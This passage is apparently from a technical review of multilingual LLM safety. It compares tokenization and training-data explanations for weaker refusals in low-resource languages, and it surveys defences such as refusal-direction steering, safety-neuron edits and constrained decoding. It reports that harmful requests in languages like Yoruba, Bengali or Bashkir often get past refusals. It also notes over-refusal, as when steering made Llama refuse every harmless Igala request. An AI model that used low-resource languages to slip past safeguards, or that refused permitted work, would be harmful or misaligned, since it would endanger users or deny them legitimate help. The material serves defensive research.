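Llama 3's accuracy stayed at 48.2% on multilingual exam questions and rose slightly on mathematics. Its Swahili results improved even though the training changed neither the tokenizer nor the number of Swahili examples. The model could evidently already process enough Swahili to recognise most of the harmful requests, and the training needed to connect them with refusals it already gave in English. Yoo and colleagues cite evidence that the internal direction for refusal is nearly parallel across languages.

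The training results show that a model can refuse reliably despite an uneven tokenizer, even one with a vocabulary as small as Llama 2's. They do not prove that missing safety examples caused the gap, since a remedy can work without removing the original cause. For example, a model might learn to refuse on weaker evidence in languages where fragmented text makes harm harder to recognise.

Some of Llama 2's results also suggest that safety examples explain only part of the gap. When the student learned from the teacher's responses instead of its own, the failure rate was 20.3% in Bengali, which was in the training set, but only 5.1% in Korean and 4.1% in Javanese, which were not. Llama 2's limited knowledge of Bengali or its tokenizer could explain this.

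### The case for and against tokenization as a cause

The best argument that tokenization contributes to the gap is that it can help create the shortage of data. If a developer allots the same number of tokens to each language, a language that needs five times as many tokens as English for the same text gets about a fifth as much content. The model then learns the language less well and may fail to recognise a harmful request, even if the request splits into ordinary words. The lower prediction error with fairer tokenizers supports the first part of this argument. Llama 2's high failure rates in Thai and Bengali are consistent with the rest, as is the evidence from English that changing how text is split into tokens can weaken refusals.

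This argument is weakest for the languages with the least text. A developer may use all the text available in these languages, so the limit is the number of documents, not the number of tokens. A better tokenizer would encode each document in fewer tokens but would not add any documents.

Safety varies a lot even when the tokenizer stays the same, which is the main evidence against tokenization as the dominant cause. Larger models are safer in Bengali than smaller ones with the same tokenizer, and safety training removes most of the gap even in languages it does not include. Tokenization also can't easily explain why Llama 3 is so much less safe in Swahili than in Thai. Swahili uses the Latin script, so byte fragments could not contribute to this result, but fertility could, since Latin-script languages can also need more tokens than English.

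Tokenization therefore probably contributes to the gap by making models weaker in some languages, especially in older models with small vocabularies. Differences in training data and safety training appear to matter more in current models. The evidence doesn't show what percentage of the gap either cause explains, because none of these experiments changed the tokenizer and then measured refusals. To measure the tokenizer's effect, researchers would have to train models with different tokenizers on the same documents, rather than the same number of tokens, and then give them the same safety training.

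## Steering internal activations instead of tokens

The effect of a logit bias depends on how the tokenizer splits a word. A developer with access to a model's internals can intervene earlier by adjusting its hidden states. If harmful requests produce similar patterns in those states in English and Hindi, one adjustment could work for both languages. It would not require a word list or expert model for each language. Dan and colleagues see the shortage of such resources as the main obstacle for methods like DExperts.

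### Computing a refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's hidden states largely controls whether it refuses, at least in English. To compute the direction, a researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model, records the hidden state at one layer and one token position, and subtracts the averages:

r = average hidden state on harmful prompts − average hidden state on harmless prompts

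To strengthen refusals, the program adds a multiple of r to the hidden state h at that layer for every token:

h′ = h + αr

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 1) for harmful English prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to a length of 1, so a prompt's score along this direction is its first number. If the model refuses only when the score is above 3, it will answer a harmful Bengali request at (2, 5), which has a score of 2. Adding 1.5 times the direction raises the score to 3.5, and the model refuses. A harmless request with a score of 1 rises to 2.5 and still gets an answer. Adding 2.5 times the direction instead would make the model refuse both requests.

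Nothing in this adjustment names a token, so the model can word its refusal in any language it knows.

### One direction in 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages, covering seven writing systems. They used 128 prompts of each kind to compute a refusal direction and tested it on 572 other harmful prompts. Before steering, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of these prompts in English, 10.0% in Thai, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

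Adding the English refusal direction lowered the rate at which models answered harmful requests in every language. Gemma 2 9B then answered none in most languages, and its rate in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%. Directions computed from German or Thai prompts worked about as well as the English one, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel. This is good evidence that a model uses much of the same refusal mechanism across scripts.

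Wang and colleagues found that the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts form distinct clusters in English but overlap more in other languages. The silhouette score measures this separation, with 1 for perfectly separate clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones. For Llama, it was 0.50 in English, 0.24 in Thai, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.22 in German. The researchers attribute unsafe answers outside English to this overlap.

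However, the score is a poor guide to which languages are unsafe. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, yet Llama answered only 3.5% of harmful requests in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's score is misleading because the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster that is still close to the harmless ones.

Their steering results also cover only harmful requests. Adding the direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too, so these results do not show how useful the steered models would be.

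### Languages with less training text

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5 14B in three more low-resource languages. The table shows the effect of adding the English direction.

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests answered, before | After |
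|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |

The direction worked almost perfectly in Belarusian, but the model still answered more than 40% of harmful requests in the other two languages. All three languages use the Cyrillic script, so script cannot explain the difference.

Part of the problem may be the layer where the program adds the direction. Ivanova steered at layer 30, where Bashkir's own direction is almost perpendicular to the English one. The Bashkir direction aligns better with the English one at layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik direction aligns best with it at layers 20 to 25. Steering each language at its own best layer might help, but Ivanova did not test this. Computing a new direction in each language is not a simple solution, because the directions from Bashkir and Tajik prompts did not usefully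 control refusals even in those languages. The study covers one model, and no native speaker checked the machine translations.

A variant of the method adds only as much of the direction as a hidden state lacks. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, sets a minimum score α and uses

h′ = h + max(0, α − h · v) × v

where v is the English direction scaled to a length of 1. With Mistral 7B, this raised the share of harmful requests refused in Igala, a Nigerian language, by 75 percentage points, while the model refused 6% of harmless requests. With Llama 3 8B, the same method made the model refuse every harmless request in Igala. A manual check also found that most apparent refusals from the smaller models were really statements that the model was unsure of the language, so the improvements are overstated.

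Faruna reports that the English direction made models refuse fewer harmful requests in Arabic, which conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues. The two studies may have counted refusals differently. Faruna found that Qwen2.5 7B refused only 11% of harmful Arabic requests before steering, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it answered only 16.3%. The studies used different requests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

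### Prompts written for a local culture

Translated test prompts may miss the ways people actually express harmful requests. For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected translations of harmful questions, then rewrote them with local phrasing and settings. The researchers computed a direction from each set and measured how much of the English direction it retained:

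retained share = (r_English · r_other) ÷ (r_English · r_English)

A share of 100% means the other language's direction extends as far along the English direction as the English direction itself does, and 0% means the two are perpendicular. The share was below 10%, and often negative, in 11 of the 12 published combinations of language and model. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Oppong and colleagues conclude that safety learned in English barely transfers to these languages.

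Their figures give little reason to attribute the failure to culture, since most of it already appears with literal translations. Literal and rewritten prompts retained almost the same share for Llama in Swahili (27.3% and 27.7%) and similar shares for Qwen in Twi (8.6% and 6.6%). Across models and languages, the probability of a standard refusal averaged about 1% for both kinds of prompt.

The study is also observational, since the researchers did not add the direction to see whether refusals increased. The published shares come from layer 16 in every model, and Ivanova's results suggest that measuring a single layer can miss a signal that is stronger in other layers.

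### Is harm unrecognised, or recognised without a refusal?

A model may answer a harmful request because its hidden states do not distinguish the request from a harmless one, or because they do but the difference does not trigger a refusal. In the two-number example, suppose harmful Bengali requests score about 2 and harmless ones about 0.5. A classifier could easily separate them, but the model would answer both because neither score reaches 3.

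In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that the lack of a trigger is the main problem. They tested three models in 23 languages, which they grouped by share of web text. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in the six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

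The researchers then scored each prompt along a direction computed from the high-resource languages. The AUC for separating harmful from harmless prompts was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance (0.5) in all of them, including some in which the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, and getting the most refusals in those languages required adding more of the direction.

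Aziz and colleagues turned this finding into a defence. A small classifier reads the hidden state once per prompt. If it labels the prompt harmful, the program adds the high-resource direction. Otherwise, the program removes the prompt's component along that direction to avoid needless refusals. The classifier needed 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. The table gives averages over the six low-resource languages.

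| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Remaining failures despite adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% | 6.3% |

The last column is the share of unrefused harmful requests that the classifier had correctly labelled. For Qwen, most of the remaining failures were requests the classifier had labelled correctly, so better classification alone would not fix them. For Gemma, the classifier had missed nearly all of the unrefused harmful requests.

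Average selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus that for harmless ones, rose from 34 to 54.5 points. With the same examples, two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, averaged 33.6 and 6.8 points. The new method slowed output by no more than 2.2%. Without examples in the target language, it still helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama less selective than before steering.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) finds both kinds of failure. The benchmark covers 18 languages in four tiers, from high-resource languages in Tier 1 to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese in Tier 4. Each of its 385 harmful prompts has a harmless counterpart with the same sentence structure and similar length. With plain translations, Llama 3.1 8B did not refuse about 8% of harmful prompts in Tier 1 and over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4.

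In the first three tiers, a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of at least 0.85, even in languages where the models often failed to refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, its performance fell close to chance in the later layers. Ifebi and colleagues therefore conclude that Tier 3 failures mostly involve a harm signal too weak to trigger refusal, while in the lowest-resource languages the signal breaks down. When they classified failures layer by layer, most were mixed, with both the harm and refusal signals weakened, and none was purely a failure to act on a strong harm signal.

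The studies disagree most clearly about Yoruba, perhaps partly because they chose different harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues used an extended version of Wang and colleagues' dataset, which takes harmful and harmless prompts from different English collections, so a classifier could partly separate them by topic or style. The matched pairs in *Minionese* make this harder, so they are a stricter test of whether the hidden states represent harm.

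*Minionese* counts every coherent response that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the model misunderstands a Yoruba request and writes something irrelevant. Its figure of 100% for Llama in Yoruba therefore does not mean that every response was harmful.

Together, the results support Aziz and colleagues for languages that a model handles moderately well. In those languages, a developer may only need to adjust a threshold or strengthen an existing signal. Where the signal is missing, the model probably has to learn more of the language first.

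### Safety neurons and sparse weight editing

A developer can also permanently change the small part of a model most involved in refusals, instead of adding a direction during generation. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for this part in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. They ranked neurons, the model's individual units, by how much each affected the output on jailbreak prompts. They kept the top 3% in each layer and discarded those that ranked equally high on ordinary prompts. Shared safety neurons are those that remained for both English and another language, and the model tended to be safer in languages with more of them.

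Zhang and colleagues then trained only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of the model's parameters, on 802 refusals translated into several languages. The table shows average unsafe response rates for Llama 3.1 8B on two multilingual benchmarks.

| Training | MultiJail | Translated AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 30.2% |
| Safety neurons, English refusals only | 11.0% | 7.2% |
| Equally many random neurons, all languages | 13.1% | 5.2% |
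| Safety neurons, all languages | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Whole model, all languages | 3.8% | 0.3% |

Training randomly chosen neurons removed more than half of the unsafe responses, so much of the benefit came from the translated refusals, but choosing the right neurons still made a large difference. Unsafe responses also became less common in languages left out of training. In Bengali, for example, the rates on the two benchmarks fell from 66% and 73% to 13% and 15%. Knowledge and mathematics scores for Gemma 2 and Qwen3 hardly changed, but the evidence that the trained models still answer harmless requests is only qualitative.

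A follow-up, *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), trains connected groups of neurons across successive layers. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average unsafe rate on MultiJail in five languages from 12.3% to 2.3%, while training shared neurons lowered it to 3.3%. In Swahili, the rates for the two methods were 2.9% and 5.4%, respectively.

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) tried simply amplifying the English safety neurons. This reduced harmful responses in several languages, but unevenly. Low-resource languages shared fewer safety neurons with English, so amplification mostly strengthened a pattern that did not match the English one.

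Sparse weight editing corrects the pattern instead. It finds a change Δ to the weights that feed the safety neurons by minimising

‖XΔ − D‖² + γ‖HΔ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

X holds the neurons' inputs on harmful prompts in other languages, and D is the gap between the neurons' current response and the English one. The first term reduces that gap. H holds the inputs on harmless prompts, so the second term discourages changes to ordinary answers. The third term keeps the edit small, and a further constraint limits it to a few independent directions. The problem has an exact solution, so the developer can find the edit in one calculation, without training.

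Liang and colleagues tested the edit on 313 harmful prompts per language. The table shows unsafe response rates before and after it.

| Model | English | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% → 0.0% | 47.6% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 46.0% | 34.8% → 36.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.9% → 1.3% | 25.2% → 10.9% | 35.1% → 20.8% | 12.5% → 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.1% → 1.0% | 12.5% → 2.9% | 31.3% → 19.2% | 15.3% → 7.7% |

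The edit helped in most cases, but Hebrew became slightly less safe in both Llama models, and Bengali remained the least safe of these languages in all three models. Combining the edit with multilingual safety training usually worked better than either alone. In Qwen2.5 7B, the combination lowered the Bengali rate to 3.5%.

### Where tokens still matter

A model computes one hidden state per token, so these methods still depend on the tokenizer. Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by reading hidden states at the fixed tokens that chat software places after every user message, which are the same in every language and never contain part of a Hindi letter. This works only if the model has already combined the fragments of the request into something meaningful. Oppong and colleagues, who read the last token of each prompt, warn that heavy fragmentation probably distorts their measurements,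 especially in Amharic.

Choosing a direction can also depend on output tokens. Wang and colleagues select the most effective candidate partly by the probability that a response begins with a typical refusal token in the given language. If refusals and ordinary answers both begin with the byte fragment E0 A4, this probability does not distinguish them. Using a direction already chosen in English avoids the problem.

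Averaging over tokens gives more weight to words that split into more pieces. Miao and colleagues average each neuron's activity over the whole response before deciding whether the neuron was active. Suppose a neuron's activity is 1 on the word "cannot" and 0 on everything else. In a ten-token English refusal, its average is 0.1. In a 40-token Bengali refusal, its average is 0.2 if the equivalent word takes eight tokens and 0.025 if it takes one. A fixed cut-off could therefore class the same neuron as active in one language and inactive in another.

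Oppong and colleagues measure refusals by their average log-probability per token. This average can rise simply because a text splits into more tokens, as can the sycophancy scores of Shah and colleagues. Refusals scored highest in Amharic, whose text splits into the most tokens, even though their total probability was lowest there, at about 0.2%.

Steering also repeats its adjustment at every token, so text split into more tokens receives more adjustments for the same content. If this seriously interfered with steering, the method of Aziz and colleagues should work worse in Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala than in Swahili and Yoruba, which use the Latin alphabet. Averaged over the three models, selectivity rose by about 20 points in the first four languages and 22 in the other two. The sample is small, but it shows no large disadvantage for non-Latin scripts.

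None of these studies compares activation steering with a token-level method in the same languages. CAST and AdaSteer both steer activations, and the main SafeDecoding experiments were in English. The evidence shows that activation steering can transfer between scripts, but not that it transfers better than changing token probabilities. A direct comparison would apply both methods to the same model and requests, and adjust their strengths until both refused the same number of harmless requests in each language.

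## Applying rules to characters and bytes

A developer who bans a word wants to block it however the model tokenizes it. Several methods therefore state the rule in characters or bytes and use software to translate it into tokens. Others change the tokenizer or the model to simplify that translation. None of these methods adds missing words to a list or judges what a sentence means. A perfect string filter built on the short Hindi list described earlier would still miss every insult not on the list and any threat made up of ordinary words.

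### Backtracking

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, developed a sampler that removes "slop", their term for phrases that language models overuse. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, for example, the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common as in human writing. The sampler stores the model's probabilities at each step and searches the text after every token. When a complete banned string appears, the program returns to the string's first token and lowers its probability:

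p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

The strength s ranges from 0, which has no effect, to 1, which divides the probability by ten billion. The program then samples again from the tokens that are still reasonably likely. If it draws the same token, it keeps the string to avoid an endless loop.

A moderate strength permits a banned word when nothing else fits. Suppose the list contains "tapestry" and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. At one point the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 99% and the next most likely word, "Mural", 0.05%. With the strength s at 0.2, "Tapestry" falls to 0.99%. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely as "Tapestry", which is below the example's cut-off of 10%, so the model still writes "Tapestry".

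With a list of 8,000 patterns, the sampler removed all of them from 1,000 stories and slightly improved the writing, as scored by GPT-5. Banning tokens with a bias of −100 lowered the score from 67.8 to 28 out of 100, mainly because it blocked too many words. For example, "catatonic" splits into *cat* and *atonic*, so banning its first token blocks every word that begins with *cat*. The comparison did not include a ban that depends on context, such as vLLM's *bad_words* setting, which would have been a stronger baseline.

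Backtracking reduced output speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures because few uses need such long lists. A safety list can be even longer, like the Russian one described earlier. But the delay comes from repeated corrections, and most models write insults far less often than clichés, so a list of insults might slow output much less. The sampler's corrections can also serve as training data. Fine-tuning Gemma on them removed 83% to 92% of the patterns with almost no change in quality and no slowdown afterwards.

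The next table traces the sampler on the Hindi word और ("and"), using the toy vocabulary from the first section after three merges.

| Step | Token | Decoded text | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E0 A4 | No complete character | Continue |
| 2 | 94 | औ | Continue |
| 3 | E0 A4 | औ and part of a character | Continue |
| 4 | B0 | और | Return to step 1 and penalise E0 A4 |

The model can still use the fragment E0 A4 everywhere else in the text, which a plain token ban would prevent. The program also searches decoded text, so it catches the word in any of its token sequences. In the Catalan translations described earlier, it would have caught *porqueria* however the model split it.

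At step 1, the penalty falls on E0 A4, a fragment that begins nearly every Hindi word. At full strength, it prevents the model from writing nearly all of those words in their usual spelling at that point. At a lower strength, the program may draw E0 A4 again, in which case it lets a violation at that position pass, even though the fragment could begin nearly any Hindi word. Penalising 94 instead, the first token that separates औ from other letters, would leave most of the language available. The published tests used creative writing and do not cover this case.

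The sampler accepts regular expressions (search patterns), so a developer could ban और without banning औरत ("woman"). The program would have to wait for one more character to check whether the word continues. The pattern would also have to treat vowel signs as part of a word, which GPT-2's splitting rule does not.

Paech and colleagues leave the suppression of toxic text to future work. They cite a related method that trains a model to output a reset token when its text becomes unsafe and then retry the sentence. That method depends on the model detecting unsafe content, not on a list of strings.

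### Checkers that follow a string or its bytes

A constraint checker blocks text that would break a rule before the model generates it. It uses an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as it reads each character or byte. When a word is banned, the state records how much of that word is already at the end of the text, and the checker masks every token that would complete it. With all six merges of the toy vocabulary, banning और requires blocking only three tokens, each in one state.

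| End of the text so far | Blocked token |
|---|---|
| No part of the word | और |
| औ | र |
| औ and the bytes E0 A4 | B0 |

Each of the word's ten token sequences ends with one of these blocked tokens, so the ban covers all ten. The automaton handles byte fragments because it can stop in the middle of a character and continue from there.

Zhang and colleagues, who converted Qwen3.8-27B to single bytes, use a similar automaton to prevent invalid UTF-8. After the first byte of a multi-byte character, it permits only bytes that can continue one. In one configuration, the software passed the output to the automaton one token late, so the automaton blocked the bytes needed to finish each character. The reply to a Chinese prompt then consisted almost entirely of replacement characters, and for a while the researchers believed that the model had not learned to write Chinese. The fault would not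 have appeared in plain English text, where each character is a single byte.

Checkers can enforce much more complex rules. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) describes a checker for program code and formatted data that permits a token only if some continuation would satisfy the grammar. In the paper's small example, the vocabulary is *a*, *b*, *c*, *ab*, *ac* and *aba*, and each unit of text must be an *a* followed by either a run of *b*s or a run of *c*s. Only *b* or *c* can come next after a single *a*, while any token except *c* can come next after *ab*.

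The program computes in advance where each token leads from each state, then takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. The script mask in *CHERRY* took about 11 microseconds, although an automaton for a few banned words would be far simpler than one for a programming language. Park and colleagues also found faults in existing checkers, some of which blocked valid tokens.

### Why a mask changes more than it bans

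A mask guarantees that the output obeys the rule, but it does not preserve the model's relative probabilities for the outputs that obey it. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) shows this with a rule that permits only two outputs, *a* and *ba*. The model starts with *a* 60% of the time and with *b* 40% of the time. After *a*, it stops 10% of the time. After *b*, it writes *a* only 1% of the time and then stops. The mask therefore produces *a* 60% of the time and *ba* 40% of the time, whereas the model's own probabilities, restricted to these two outputs, are about 94% and 6%.

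Without a mask, the model would write exactly *a* in 6% of outputs and exactly *ba* in 0.4%. Among the outputs that obey the rule, only 6.25% begin with *b*. With the mask, 40% of outputs begin with *b*, because the mask permits both openings and then forces the model to complete an output that obeys the rule.

To obtain the true conditional distribution, a program would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would obey the rule unaided after that token. Calculating that chance means considering all possible continuations, which usually takes too much computation. Alpay and Senturk prove that the error from masking depends on how much this chance varies among the permitted tokens.

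The error should be larger for words that split into several tokens. Suppose a model begins the next Hindi word with औ 5% of the time, and 98% of those words would be और. If the program bans और with a mask, the model still begins with औ 5% of the time and then has to end the word differently, which may produce a rare word or a misspelling. Under the true conditional distribution, it would begin with औ only about 0.1% of the time. A ban on an English word with its own token avoids this problem because the mask acts before the model has written any part of the word. Backtracking to the start of the word also reduces the error, since the model can choose a different word.

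Both papers are about structured output, not harmful text. A checker can enforce a list of banned words exactly, but the resulting text may still be worse in Hindi than in English.

### Character probabilities from a token model

Some safety methods need the probability of a piece of text, which a token model does not provide directly. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the small open model OLMo 2 1B. After "Hello", the model gives the token " world" a probability of 3%. If the prompt ends in "Hello wor", the probability of "ld" is only 0.05%, because the tokenizer never splits "world" at that point and the split therefore did not appear in training.

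The solution is to add up the probabilities of all token sequences that cover the text:

P(text begins with x) = Σ P(t₁, …, tₖ)

The sum runs over token sequences whose text begins with x and whose last token is the first to reach the end of x. That token may extend beyond x.

Suppose a model with the six-merge toy vocabulary starts its output with the token और 2% of the time and with the token औ 1% of the time. Ignoring rarer spellings, the text begins with the character औ 3% of the time, and the next character is र in two-thirds of those cases. A program that tokenized औ and read the next-token probabilities would find almost no chance of र, because the tokenizer would have merged the two characters into और. A filter that relied on those probabilities would miss the most likely continuation.

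The number of token sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so each method avoids listing them all. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, keep only the most probable sequences at each step. This approximation loses little for GPT-2 and the text "Hello, worl", where a single sequence, ending in " world", accounts for 98.2% of the total probability.

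In *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024) try each possible last token and use the canonical tokenization for everything before it. The number of model runs is at most the length of the text in bytes times the length of the longest token. Hayase and colleagues' ByteSampler uses the fact that BPE determines the tokenization of all but a short stretch at the end of the text. For 100 characters of English, it processed an average of 24.24 tokens, compared with 23.51 for ordinary tokenization and about 2 × 10³⁰ for a full search.

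The next table shows how often each method predicted the next character correctly when the prompt could end anywhere.

| Method | English, OLMo 2 1B | Chinese, Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokenization | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| Best method that removes and regenerates the last tokens | 76.3% | 49.6% |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 52.7% |

The two correction methods score lower in Chinese than in English partly because Chinese has many more characters to choose from.

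ByteSampler and Phan and colleagues' method count only canonical sequences, but a word ban makes non-canonical sequences relatively more likely. Vieira and colleagues' method includes them, so it is better suited to checking whether a banned word can still appear.

Correcting the end of a prompt requires a small amount of computation once. Generating text one byte at a time repeats the work for each byte, so it requires more computation per character in scripts with multi-byte characters.

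*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) describes two conversions that take less computation because they need only one model run. In its example, a model writing "Tiramisu" has reached "Tiram" and gives the tokens *isu*, *isk* and *is* probabilities of 50%, 12.5% and 12.5%. The approximate conversion ignores *is*, because finding what follows it would need another run. After "is", the byte *u* therefore gets 80% and *k* gets 20%. The exact conversion adds a marker for the end of a token, so *u* gets 66.7%, and *k* and the marker get 16.7% each.

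Byte probabilities also make it possible to combine models with different tokenizers, which ALIGNBEAM can do only for some words. Hayase and colleagues applied the expert and anti-expert formula to Llama 3.1 8B, using the instruction-trained version of OLMo 2 1B as the expert and the version before that training as the anti-expert. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, while the expert alone scored 51.9%. The experiment did not measure refusals, and none of these four papers reports a safety test.

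A developer could use the same approach to apply SafeDecoding across different vocabularies, but its limit of two tokens would become two bytes, which is less than one Hindi letter, so the limit would have to be set in characters or words.

### Byte-level models

In a pure byte-level model, every string of bytes has exactly one token sequence. A ban that blocks the last token of a forbidden sequence once the earlier tokens match therefore cannot miss the string because it was split into different tokens. The same visible text can still have more than one Unicode encoding, so a ban on one encoding can miss another.

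Characters and bytes are uniform units, but the number of units per word still varies between languages. The word "Nepali" takes three times as many bytes in Hindi as in English. Altıntaş and Raffel (2026) point out in *MoTo* that byte-level models therefore do not guarantee fairness between languages. Zhang and colleagues found that repetition penalties also stop working at this level.

Their conversion took 178.6 hours on eight H200 processors. On most mathematics, coding and general-knowledge tests, the converted model's scores were within the margin of error of the original's. Accuracy at deleting a character from Chinese text rose from 62.0% to 94.5%. The next table shows the main drawbacks, with the language test run without step-by-step reasoning.

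| Measure | Original | Byte-level |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters per second | 33.1 | 7.7 |
| English characters per second | 115.4 | 24.3 |
| Seconds to start replying to 65,536 bytes of Chinese | 4.5 | 29.6 |
| Languages it could still write, of 22 | 21 | 11 |

The converted model could no longer write properly in Hindi, Thai, Korean, Greek and Hebrew, among other languages. Asked in Hindi for the capital of India, it answered "Hindi". It could still copy a sentence accurately in all 22 languages, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the additional training, which used only Chinese and English. They did not test safety. Any refusals the original model gave in Hindi or Thai would need retesting after such a conversion.

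Training a byte-level model from scratch also takes a lot of computation. Marathe and colleagues compared models with about one billion parameters and found that byte-level models used about 4.8 times as much computation as token models on the same text. The byte-level models did worse on small training budgets but overtook the token models on larger ones.

### Encoding characters by script

Land and Arnett's SCRIPT encoding replaces UTF-8 as the starting point for BPE. Before any merges, every character in every language takes two tokens. The first, a block token, identifies the character's script and whether it is a letter, a number or another type of character. The second, an index token, identifies the character within that block. The encoding needs 468 block tokens and 1,448 index tokens, and it divides large scripts such as Chinese and Hangul into several blocks.

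SCRIPT should make script masks more reliable. In *CHERRY*, the model wrote forbidden Korean characters with byte fragments that the mask had to exempt. With SCRIPT, a program could mask the Hangul block tokens without affecting emoji or rare Chinese characters. An index token still doesn't identify a character by itself, because characters in different scripts share the same index tokens.

Land and Arnett also forbid merges that join part of one character to another. Without this rule, one Thai vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens contained 42,831 that mixed complete and partial characters. The rule removed all such tokens from SCRIPT vocabularies and most from byte-level ones, so developers can adopt it without changing the encoding. It also slightly reduced the average number of tokens per text.

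For ordinary text, SCRIPT makes little difference after merging. With its own splitting rule, it used 0.323 tokens per Hindi character, compared with 0.325 for bytes with GPT-4o's rule. It did worse on Thai, using 0.336 tokens per character compared with 0.316. SCRIPT mainly helps with characters that the vocabulary has not learned. Land and Arnett did not train a language model with SCRIPT, so its effects on text quality and safety are unknown.

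### Fairer vocabularies

*Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary byte-level BPE with three alternatives in English and ten other languages used in Southeast Asia, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai. Parity-aware BPE chooses each merge to help the language that currently needs the most tokens. MYTE replaces UTF-8 with shorter codes for meaningful parts of words. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) has no fixed vocabulary and groups bytes into patches according to how predictable the bytes are.

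The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for each method, all on the same 100 million sentences. In the table, relative length is the number of tokens (or patches) compared with English, averaged over the other ten languages. The last three columns show average accuracy on multilingual tests of inference, cause and effect, and story completion. Random guessing would score 33.3%, 50% and 50%.

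| Method | Relative length | Training hours | Inference | Cause and effect | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level BPE | 1.73 | 68 | 40.6% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Parity-aware BPE | 1.24 | 87 | 40.4% | 58.7% | 56.7% |
| MYTE | 1.23 | 300 | 42.5% | 54.9% | 50.6% |
| BLT | 2.87 | 160 | 36.3% | 53.3% | 56.5% |

Parity-aware BPE greatly reduced the token gap, with modest drawbacks. The average relative length for Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai fell from 2.18 to 1.22, but the fairer vocabulary did not make the model more accurate. MYTE was best at inference and translation, though it took more than four times as long to train as ordinary BPE. BLT had the widest gap, although it works directly on bytes.

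English made up 89.7% of the training sentences and Lao 0.01%, so even with a better vocabulary, the model had little Lao text to learn from. *TokSuite* found that tokens per word did not predict how well models handled altered text, and *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) states a broader conclusion in its title.

Lee and colleagues did no safety training, so they did not test whether fairer vocabularies improve refusals. Fairer vocabularies would probably help token-level rules by making limits and windows cover more similar amounts of text in each language. But even if average token counts were equal across languages, a particular banned word might not have its own token. Parity-aware BPE also needs translated sentences, which may not exist for the languages that most need help.

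MoTo uses a separate tokenizer of 8,000 tokens for each of 21 languages. Together they form a shared vocabulary of 119,716 tokens. A one-billion-parameter model with MoTo was more accurate than a model using Llama 3's tokenizer in 18 languages and about as good in English. The largest gains were in languages such as Farsi, Chinese, Japanese, Turkish and Vietnamese.

The program has to identify the language before it can choose a tokenizer, which is difficult for mixed text. In a small arithmetic experiment, sending 10% of inputs to a random tokenizer lowered accuracy to about that of a byte-level model. The shared vocabulary could also give a model more ways to spell a banned word, so a developer would still need to apply the ban to text. Altıntaş and Raffel tested only base models, which have no safety training.

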